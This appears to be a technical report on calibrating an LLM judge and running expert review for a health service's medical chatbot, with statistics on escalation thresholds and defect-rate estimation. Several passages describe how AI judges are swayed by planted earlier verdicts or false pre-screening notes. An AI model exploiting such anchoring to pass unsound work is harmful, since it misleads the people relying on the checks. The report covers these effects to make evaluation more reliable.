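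Jin, Tao and colleagues (May 2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question whether higher confidence goes with higher agreement. Trust or Escalate relies on the error rate rising as the threshold loosens, but they found datasets where simulated annotators didn't follow that pattern. They reran Trust or Escalate's method with newer open models and a target of 85% agreement. It met the target in about 90% of runs on two datasets, as guaranteed, but in only 73.6% on the summaries and 46.9% on a dataset about helpful and harmless replies.

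The paper's remedy is to train a small neural network to rank cases by how likely the judge is to agree with people. This raised the success rates to 79.2% and 51.6%, still far below 90%. Training used roughly 3,000 extra examples for each dataset, and labelling that many would cost the health service $60,000 even with one expert per case. As the paper defines the network's inputs, five annotators with five examples each would also mean 155 calls to the judge for every case. The more useful lesson for a service is to hold back some labelled cases and check whether the promised error rate holds on them.

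The August method, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), is the closest to what the health service needs. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), from the same month, notes that existing guarantees for judges covered only choices between two answers. In the August method, the judge decides whether a single answer is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again with the top three results. If it is still too uncertain, it hands the case over. The method sets one threshold for each attempt.

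With a 20% error limit, the second attempt raised coverage from 7% to 82% for Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, and from 40% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B on another. The paper credits the retrieved evidence, but its control experiment on one dataset suggests that much of the gain there came from the new prompt. Qwen3-8B decided 5% of cases without a second attempt, 74% with one, and 57% when the second prompt left the space for search results empty. A service should run the same control before paying for searches.

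A 20% limit is also far too loose for medical answers. With a 5% limit, no judge decided more than 21% of cases on any dataset, and most decided almost none.

The guarantee is also weaker than it first appears. The method searches over many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the most coverage, so a pair is more likely to pass by chance than when thresholds are tested from strict to loose. The large coverage figures come from a version that does not fully correct for this search and so lacks a full proof. With the full correction, which Badshah and colleagues also report, coverage for Qwen3-8B at the 20% limit fell from 82% to 5% on one dataset and from 74% to 30% on another. They consider the correction far too cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, and the error rates in their tests did stay within the limit.

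### Where the guarantee stops

A single threshold for the whole service controls only the average defect rate. The health service's judge passes 94,152 answers a month, of which 226 (0.24%) are defective. That would meet a limit of 0.5%, even though 1.1% of the answers it passes on dosing, pregnancy and emergencies are defective.

The solution is to set a separate threshold for each stakes class, but the judge then decides fewer cases itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions. With a separate threshold for each group, it never exceeded the limit on the easier benchmark, but the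 share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark, one of the two main models declined every question.

A group with too few labelled cases can't pass the test even if it has no errors. Testing several groups also increases the number of cases each one needs. If the health service wants 90% confidence that the thresholds for all three classes hold at once, it has to divide δ by three, which raises the number of error-free cases each class needs for a 5% limit from 45 to 67.

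The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. The previous section's set of 300 answers with 100 planted defects therefore can't be reused to certify a threshold, because a third of its answers are defective. Certifying a threshold requires a random sample of real answers from each class.

Some differences between calibration and use do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. But this result can't be relied on in general. Badshah and colleagues say that any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged calls for a new calibration, and gradual changes over time can also require one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence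 had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

Even a perfect calibration guarantees only agreement with the people who supplied the labels. One example in Trust or Escalate compares two answers to the question of who Nikola Tesla was. The first calls Tesla "a great electrical engineer". The second is longer, refers to Tesla as "she" and credits "her" with discovering alternating current. Mistral-7B was confident enough to decide the case and preferred the longer answer. Every human annotator did too, so the method counts the decision as a success despite that answer's errors.

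The main results in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* are based on labels from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, instead of people. The model compared each answer with a reference, and its verdicts were treated as the truth. On one dataset with a 15% limit, Qwen3-14B decided 56% of cases under these labels, but none when an answer had to match the reference exactly. For the health service, the equivalent risk is a defect that the pharmacist and the judge both miss, because the threshold will then let similar answers through.

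Confident errors are the most serious limit, because no threshold on the judge's confidence will escalate them. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B each medical exam question eight times. On one standard question set, all eight answers agreed from the start for 746 questions, and they were wrong for 100 of those. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer of these errors, but repeating the question still wouldn't reveal the ones that remained.

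To find these errors, Wang and colleagues had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, showed it the results and asked the question eight more times. Across the benchmarks and models they tested, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%. They combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a threshold on the combined result. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0% instead of 13.4%.

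That is a real improvement, but most wrong answers remained after the challenge. If the health service's judge has no product table, it may pass the syrup answer with high confidence every time. Only a check that ignores the judge's confidence, such as a fixed floor or a random audit, can reliably select that answer for review.

The error rates in these studies also leave out the cases that the judges handed over. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* labels these cases "human review", but a footnote says that nobody reviewed them and that the study excluded them. *Trust or Escalate* and *SCOPE* likewise measure agreement only on the cases their judges decided. None of the three studies shows how accurate the judge and human reviewers would be together.

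People may do worse than usual on these cases. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each pair of chatbot answers, an average of 90.2% of people agreed with the majority on the cases the judges decided, but only 81.5% did on the cases the judges handed over. The health service assumes that its experts catch 90% of defects, which may be too high for the 500 low-confidence passes at the start of this section. The service should measure the catch rate on handed-over cases separately, to check that it is at least the 56% needed for reading them to pay for itself.

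## Running the expert review

The health service assumes that its experts catch 90% of the defects in the answers they read. Whether real experts catch that many depends partly on who reads each answer, what they see, how long they have, how they record a verdict and who settles disagreements.

### Who reads the answer

The right expert is someone likely to notice the defect. A pharmacist should spot a wrong dose, but a midwife may be better at judging an answer about bleeding in pregnancy, and an emergency nurse one about chest pain. The service should sort the answers in its top class by subject before assigning reviewers, and let reviewers pass on any answer they can't judge to someone else.

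Cheaper generalists with AI suggestions are a risky substitute for specialists, because the review exists for the cases where the AI is wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians, though not specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that gain.

In practice, teams often choose reviewers based on who is available. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The team paid 18 experts to write example conversations, then held three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each, to improve the LLM judge's criteria. One developer guessed that the team's own criteria were a six out of ten and that expert input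 could raise them to a nine.

Next the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over because they thought the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria. They used the judge to compare their chatbot with a GPT model.

Spending scarce expert time on the criteria rather than on rating seems sensible for a teaching chatbot. It would be dangerous for checking children's medicine doses, because a developer won't learn the strength of the syrup from the rubric. A team that wants non-experts to do the rating should at least have experts and non-experts label the same cases first.

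### What the reviewer sees and records

The reviewer needs the question, the answer, the user's country, the rubric and the sources for checking facts. The reviewer should not see the judge's verdict, explanation or confidence score, at least at first.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten forms of AI help for people checking sentences written by Gemini. There were 1,918 sentences. An AI rater decided the ones it was confident about, and people recruited online rated the other 280. Unlike the threshold studies in the previous section, this study measured the accuracy of the AI and human ratings combined. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the combination on 89.3%. When people also saw search results and quotations selected by the AI, the combination reached 91.3%. Showing people the AI's labels, reasoning and confidence led them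 to rely on the AI too much.

As people got more practice, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the more leading kinds of help reduced it. A service that gives its pharmacists search results should therefore test now and then whether the results still help.

Reviewers also need enough time to check the sources. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI and moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

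On the form, reviewers should give a verdict on each criterion, and name the source they checked, before giving an overall verdict. "Dose: wrong, according to the product label" is much easier to verify later than "unsafe". The software should save the first verdict separately from any revision, so that the service's staff can see what changed the reviewer's mind. If two reviewers disagree, a third decides without knowing who gave which verdict.

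### Why the first verdict sticks

A reviewer who sees "pass" before reading the answer may stop checking early, because agreeing takes no effort and disagreeing means finding an error and defending the finding. Psychologists use "anchoring" for the influence of a first value on later judgments, and "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. If the judge passes the syrup answer, the risk is an error of omission in which the pharmacist never looks up the bottle.

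Experts trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that physicians would have done better without AI.

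Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave readers a reason to trust them, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

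Citations can make bad advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The difference is large, though it comes from few cases.

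Jain and colleagues, however, found that evidence helped, probably because their evidence came without a verdict, so people had to draw their own conclusions.

A model's suggestions can also influence annotators. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment in which 410 people gave more than 7,000 sets of labels to quotes from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't save time, though annotators may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful they were. People who saw them felt more confident and adopted many of them. When the researchers used those labels to score the model, its measured performance rose significantly. Experts should therefore label the calibration set without seeing the judge's verdict.

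*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks like their real work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care. Pharmacists who take the job seriously may therefore show less automation bias than the worst figures. The service can test this by having half its reviewers read 100 answers without the judge's verdict while the other half read the same answers with it. At $20 a review, reading each answer once in each condition would cost $4,000.

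### When nearly every answer is sound

Only 1 in 20 answers in the top class is unsound, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is a problem even for a reviewer who never sees the judge's verdict. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. Its own analysis of 29 publications found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a rare target, but didn't reliably lose the ability to tell targets from everything else. Professional experience made no reliable difference.

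If the health service's experts missed 30–40% of defects, 15 to 20 dangerous answers would reach users each month instead of 5, and the remaining harm would rise from $100,000 to $300,000–$400,000. The research concerns visual searches, such as looking for tumours or weapons, so the effect on reading may be smaller. But most studies of rare targets used rates of 2–5%, which is close to the rate in the top class.

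Urging people to be careful doesn't reliably help. In Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, signing a pledge reduced misses in a letter search but not in mammograms. Falsely telling people that they had missed cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found that honest feedback after every case was associated with a stronger low prevalence effect, probably because people are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find.

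A better approach is to have pharmacists read the 1,000 top-class answers together with the 585 flagged answers on symptoms and medicines, which raises the share of defective answers in the queue from 5% to about 12%. This adds no cost, since the service already pays for both sets of reviews. It may not help much with dosing errors, though, if reviewers come to expect defects only in the symptom answers.

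*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* points to a different cause and suggests that shorter sessions might help. One expert in the chatbot study could write only two or three practice conversations, about 15 to 20 minutes' work, before the repetition became tiring. Neither source gives a safe limit for reading medical answers. If the service limited each pharmacist to two hours of review a day, it would need seven part-time pharmacists to cover the 264 hours a month over 21 working days. The service could then compare how many defects the pharmacists catch at the start and end of a session, and adjust the limit.

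### Three remedies

The simplest way to keep the judge from influencing experts is to have them give their first verdict without seeing the judge's. In the top class this costs almost nothing, because an expert reads every answer whatever the judge decides. It is harder in the middle class, where pharmacists who receive only flagged answers can infer the judge's verdict from the queue. Adding 100 randomly chosen answers that the judge passed would cost $2,000, but those reviews can also count towards the random audit. Reviewers would still know that most symptom answers in the queue were suspect, so they would probably reject too many.

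If the review stays blind throughout, the experts can't use what the judge has found. In Chanda's study, physicians corrected almost five errors for every right answer they gave up, and *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports similarly encouraging results. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses, but cardiologists who used the AI usually caught them and made fewer errors overall.

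The service can keep some of this benefit by showing the expert the judge's findings after the expert has committed to a verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling text, then had an expert settle the disagreements. The model had found some examples the annotators missed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, so waiting need not remove the benefit.

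But the service should reveal only the judge's flags, not its passes. Suppose the judge and the expert miss defects independently. After a blind reading of the top class, the expert has approved 52 answers that the judge flagged, 4 of them defective, and rejected 9 defective answers that the judge passed. In Chanda's study, physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong, and gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the AI was wrong. At those rates, revealing the flags would recover about 2.6 defects, worth $51,000, though the expert would also reject 17 sound answers. Revealing the passes would let through about 3.2 defects that the expert had already caught, at a cost of $64,000.

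The software should reopen an answer only when the expert approved it but the judge flagged it. Rechecking the 52 cases at three minutes each would cost about $300 in expert time. The screen should show the suspicious passage and a source, not the judge's 95% confidence score.

The third remedy is to plant defects to test whether reviewers are still checking. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) describe a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people who tire of checking a model's labels gradually start agreeing with them. They propose adding deliberately wrong labels and rewarding the people who notice. Blind reviewers don't see any labels, so the service would plant defective answers instead.

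Planted cases can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped mainly by making targets seem more common. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the researchers had planted each kind, so a pharmacist who sees only planted decimal-point errors may get no better at noticing a missing pregnancy warning.

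Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage and telling the screener afterwards. The health service could plant 50 defects a month among its top-class answers, as long as the software kept them from reaching users. Writing them at 15 minutes each would cost $1,500 a month, and reviewing them another $1,000. Catching one extra dosing defect every eight months would cover both costs.

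| Remedy | Monthly cost in the top class | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first verdict | Almost nothing | Wastes the judge's correct flags |
| Revealing flags after an approval | About $300 | Reviewers reject some sound answers |
| 50 planted defects | $2,500 | May help only with similar defects |

The service can use all three. If reviewers caught 45 of the 50 planted defects, their true catch rate for similar defects would plausibly lie between 78% and 97%, so one month's result is too uncertain to judge an individual pharmacist.

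### Verdicts passed between models

Models are also vulnerable to anchoring, which matters when a cheap judge escalates cases to a stronger one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note giving a low score from an earlier attempt. Although the earlier scores were random, seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

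The team also tested GPT-4.1 on messages that a compliance system had already classified. When the original label was wrong, the model corrected it in 21.6% of cases if the prompt left the label out, but in only 11.3% if the prompt included it. In a separate set, showing the model a deliberately wrong label changed 17 of 167 correct verdicts to match that label. A service that sends doubtful cases to a stronger judge with the first verdict attached may therefore get that verdict repeated instead of an independent judgment.

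Giving the judge tools doesn't solve this. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had finished its task. A false note that an expert had pre-screened the work overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The two Claude judges usually investigated and reached the right conclusion, but then deferred to the note. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success.

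A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones, where the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning worked on the compliance labels but not on the numerical scores. It is safer to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt, along with anything that implies it, such as a file name containing "suspected_defects". The service can compare the verdicts afterwards in ordinary code.

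### When a second expert pays

After one expert reads the top class, 5 defective answers remain, with an expected harm of $100,000. A second reading of all 1,000 answers costs $20,000, so it pays if the second expert catches more than 20% of the defective answers the first one missed. A second expert who caught 90% of defective answers, independently of the first, would prevent $90,000 of harm. In the middle class, a second reading of the 585 flagged answers would cost $11,700 and the remaining expected harm is $14,400, so the second expert would have to catch more than 81% of the remaining defective answers for the reading to pay.

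A second reader may fall short of the 20% threshold, because experts with the same training and sources tend to miss the same things. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed answers assume the wrong syrup strength, and neither pharmacist has a product table to check it against. The fifth is a slip that a second reader has a 90% chance of noticing. The second reading then prevents $18,000 of harm and costs $20,000. Buying the product table would do far more good, because it would help the pharmacists catch the other four errors.

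The service can measure this with the 100 planted defects in its calibration set, which two experts have already labelled independently. If each expert missed 10 and their errors were unrelated, they would have about one miss in common. If they had 8 in common, the second expert would have caught only 2 of the first one's 10 misses, and the second reading would just break even.

It also helps to review the answers on which the judge and the first expert disagreed. The table covers the 955 answers left after the first expert has removed 45 defective ones, ignoring any sound answers the expert wrongly rejected. It compares a case where the judge's misses are unrelated to the expert's with the earlier example, where the judge also missed 4 of the 5 defective answers the expert missed.

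| Answers the first expert approved | Number | Cost of second reading | Harm remaining | Share the second expert must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses, judge flagged | 52 | $1,040 | $80,000 | 1.3% |
| Unrelated misses, judge passed | 903 | $18,060 | $20,000 | 90% |
| Shared misses, judge flagged | 49 | $980 | $20,000 | 4.9% |
| Shared misses, judge passed | 906 | $18,120 | $80,000 | 23% |

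In both cases, it is worth paying a second reader to check the answers that the judge flagged but the first expert approved. If misses are unrelated, this should also work better than showing the first expert the flag. At a 90% catch rate, a fresh reader would find 3.6 of the 4 defects instead of 2.6, for about $730 more. The service should mix these answers into the ordinary queue so that the second reader doesn't know they are disputed.

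It is harder to decide whether a second expert should read the answers that both the judge and the first expert approved. If the judge and the expert miss defects independently, so few defects remain that a second reading is hardly worth the money. If they tend to miss the same defects, there is much more harm to prevent, but another pharmacist doing the same job may miss those defects too. The second reader should therefore check these answers differently, for example by calculating the dose from the product label before reading the model's answer.

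## Estimating overall quality from a small number of expert labels

The 1,585 answers that the health service's experts read each month are a poor guide to its overall quality. Of these, 194 (12.2%) are defective, compared with 1.13% of all 100,000 answers. The 12.2% figure would rise if the judge raised fewer false alarms, even though users would get the same answers.

The judge's own count is wrong too, since it flags 5.85% of all answers and most of those flags are false alarms.

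### Giving every answer a known chance of review

The experts' figure is biased because they are more likely to review risky answers. The service can remove the bias by weighting each reviewed answer, provided every answer has a known, nonzero chance of review. An answer with a 1-in-200 chance of review represents 200 answers, so a defect in it counts as 200 defects.

Suppose the service draws 500 answers at random from the 98,415 that its experts would not otherwise read. Each answer has about a 1 in 197 chance of being drawn, so if the experts find 5 defects in the sample, those count as about 984. The 194 defects from the regular reading count once each, because those answers were certain to be read. The estimated total is 1,178 defects, or 1.18% of all answers, which is close to the true rate.

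The estimate is right on average but imprecise. The defect rate in the sample, five in 500 answers, could easily be higher or lower than the true rate by chance, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 2,500.

Uneven weights make the number of labels a poor guide to precision. Dobi and colleagues therefore show an effective sample size on Pinterest's dashboards:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

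The health service has 1,585 labels with a weight of 1 and 500 with a weight of 197, so its effective sample size is about 516. The 1,585 regular reviews protect users but add very little to what the service knows about its overall defect rate.

At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. Without a reasonable minimum chance of selection, a single draw can badly distort an estimate. For example, if an answer with a 1-in-5,000 chance were selected and found defective, it would count as 5,000 defects, more than four times the true total.

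These calculations treat the experts' labels as correct. If experts miss one defect in ten, the estimated defect rate will be about a tenth too low, however many answers they read.

### Adding the judge's verdicts

The judge has already graded every answer, and prediction-powered inference uses those verdicts to make the estimate more precise. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. The method is easiest to follow with a feature more common than defects, so suppose the service wants to know how many of its 9,000 answers on symptoms and medicines tell the reader when to see a doctor.

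1. The judge reads all 9,000 and finds that 70% do.
2. Experts label a random 200 and find that 124 do (62%).
3. On the same 200, the judge had said that 146 do (73%), so it overstates the share by 11 points.
4. The corrected estimate is 70% − 11 points, or 59%.

In general:

estimate = average judge score over all cases + average of (expert − judge) over the labelled cases

The result is lower than the experts' 62% because the judge approved 73% of the sample but only 70% of the full set. The sample was probably a little better than the full set, and the method adjusts the estimate for that.

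The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the experts' sample is random. Its precision does depend on the judge. With *n* labelled cases and *N* others, the variance is

Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − expert) / n

The second term is small if the judge and the experts usually agree. If they disagreed on 30 of the 200 answers, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the experts' labels alone. Without the judge, the service would have needed about 330 expert labels for the same precision.

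For rare defects, the same method can make the estimate worse. The judge makes about 5,170 errors in 100,000 answers, far more than the 1,130 defects the service wants to count, and the correction adds noise from those errors. A refined version called PPI++ solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the variance. For the service's defect rate, the best λ is about 0.15, so the judge has little influence on the estimate.

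An older approach corrects the flag rate using the judge's error rates. It is the method that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges:

defect rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the service this gives (5.85 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1.13%. But if the service had measured the false alarm rate as 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 1.8%, and at 5.5% it would be 0.5%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this method is never more precise than basic prediction-powered inference, and equally precise only if the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using labels for a random tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were an almost useless 76 to 96 points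 wide with the error-rate method, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

The differences are also large for the health service. Here are the approximate margins if experts label 1,000 answers drawn at random from the whole service.

| Method | 95% margin around a 1.13% defect rate |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±0.66 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±1.84 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.39 points |
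| PPI++ | ±0.62 points |

Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge altogether, and the third is barely better.

One attraction of the error-rate method is that a team can measure the rates once and reuse them for other models, but a judge's error rates can change with the model it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the gap between one judge's catch rate and its false alarm rate on biology questions was 38 points for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 9 points for answers from Gemma 3. Comparing two models with shared error rates can rank the better one lower with high confidence, as happened in Fiedler's tests. This is another reason to recalibrate when the model writing the answers changes.

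### How many labels the judge saves

Kim turns the variance into a way of planning a study. Let *n\** be the number of labels the study would need from experts alone, *N* the number of cases the judge rates, and π the share of those that experts also label. R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. It is 0 if the judge's ratings are no help in predicting the experts' and 1 if they predict them perfectly. The design is precise enough when

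σ²/n* = (1/N) × [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) × σ²(1 − R²)]

where σ² is the variance of the experts' ratings. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if experts labelled all *N* cases, and the second is the penalty for relying on the judge for the rest.

Suppose a study would need 200 expert labels without the judge, and R² is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 cases, 65 expert labels are enough. Having the judge rate more cases would save at most five more labels, because the number of expert labels can't fall below *n\**(1 − R²), which is 60 here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb, that an R² of 0.70 cuts the labels needed by about 70%.

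These figures come from the formula rather than an experiment, so their accuracy depends on the R² put into it. A small pilot can easily overestimate R². If the true value were 0.50, the 65 labels would be equivalent to about 126 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

For the health service's defect rate, R² is only about 0.11. A study that needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need about 887 with it. The 113 labels saved would have cost $2,260 at $20 each, and running the judge over all 100,000 answers costs $2,000.

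| Judge | R² for the whole service |
|---|---|
| Catches 80% of defects, flags 5% of sound answers | 0.11 |
| Catches every defect, flags 5% of sound answers | 0.18 |
| Catches 80% of defects, flags 1% of sound answers | 0.38 |

When estimating overall quality, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every defect. Dobi and colleagues found this in their own work. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong, so they tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as the catch rate stays acceptable. The service needs the opposite when choosing answers for experts to review, because missing a dosing error is far worse than raising a false alarm. It may be worth running the judge with two settings, one for each job.

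### The factor-of-two limit

Kim's example cuts the number of expert labels by two-thirds. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades cannot cut the number by more than half.

The two results are consistent. In both, the judge can multiply the value of each expert label by at most 1/(1 − R²). Kim calculates how many expert labels the judge saves for a given R², and Dorner and colleagues show how high R² can be. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the graded model answers correctly, R² cannot exceed 0.5, so each expert label counts for at most two.

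The health service's answers are sound 98.87% of the time, and its judge is right less often, about 94.8% of the time, so the limit applies. The 0.11 is far below that limit because the theorem gives only the best possible case.

A more accurate judge allows a higher multiplier, up to 2/ε if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. Kim's R² of 0.70 corresponds to a multiplier of 3.3, which requires a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model. For the health service, the judge could make no more than about 680 errors in 100,000 answers, instead of 5,170.

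The limit matters most for frontier models. If a new model is better than every available judge, and judging an answer is about as hard as writing it, no amount of judge output can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Dorner and colleagues tested this with judges such as GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the judges saved more than half the labels only when strong models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

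Kim's example is still realistic in some settings. Grading can be much easier than answering, such as when the judge has a reference answer or can run a test. Many services use a cheap model to write answers and could afford a much better one to grade them. The proof also assumes that every case has the same chance of getting an expert label, so a service can do better by choosing more carefully which cases experts label.

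von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, show how little a weak judge can add. They evaluated systems that search for documents and then answer a question from them. One thing they measured was how often the system behaved properly, which meant answering correctly when the search had found the right documents and declining to answer when it hadn't. With 200 human-labelled cases, the 95% interval was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 cases graded by GPT-4o mini narrowed it only to 0.080, and the average error of the estimate hardly changed.

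The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so about 75 more human labels would have narrowed this one as much as those 5,000 judged cases did. The judge probably helped so little because of false positives again, since it accepted 43% of this system's wrong answers. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a current judge should do better, but a service can find out only by measuring R² on its own answers.

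*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found only a marginal gain from PPI++ in a test where a model's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

### False findings at high agreement

Many researchers skip the correction and run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores after checking that it agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that high agreement does little to prevent false findings. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but in one simulation with a kappa of 0.81, the tests still showed a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

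A likely explanation is that a judge with high agreement has little random error, so a small but consistent bias towards one group stands out and looks like a real difference.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo then had six language models score the essays and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the weighted kappa between the averaged scores and the raters' scores was 0.66, which would satisfy many reviewers. But the raw model scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models scored essays about being busy too high. With the correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples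 of labelled essays, and the corrected method produced a false finding in 3.7% of them.

The same could happen if the health service compared two models. Suppose the new model writes longer answers and the judge slightly prefers long answers. The judge's scores would go up, and the manager might replace a good model with a worse one. Dorner and colleagues calculate that if a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, its raw scores are guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. Most rankings will be more reliable than this worst case, but competing models usually differ by only a few points.

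Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, applies the correction automatically. The advice that comes with it is fairly simple:

- Aim for an R² of at least 0.4. Each expert label is then worth about 1.5, and kappa is typically around 0.6.
- Don't use the judge for this purpose if R² is below 0.2.
- Have people label at least 30 randomly chosen cases for each model or group. Below 15, evalstats won't report corrected results.
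- Revise the judge's prompt on different cases from the ones used for the correction.
- Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.

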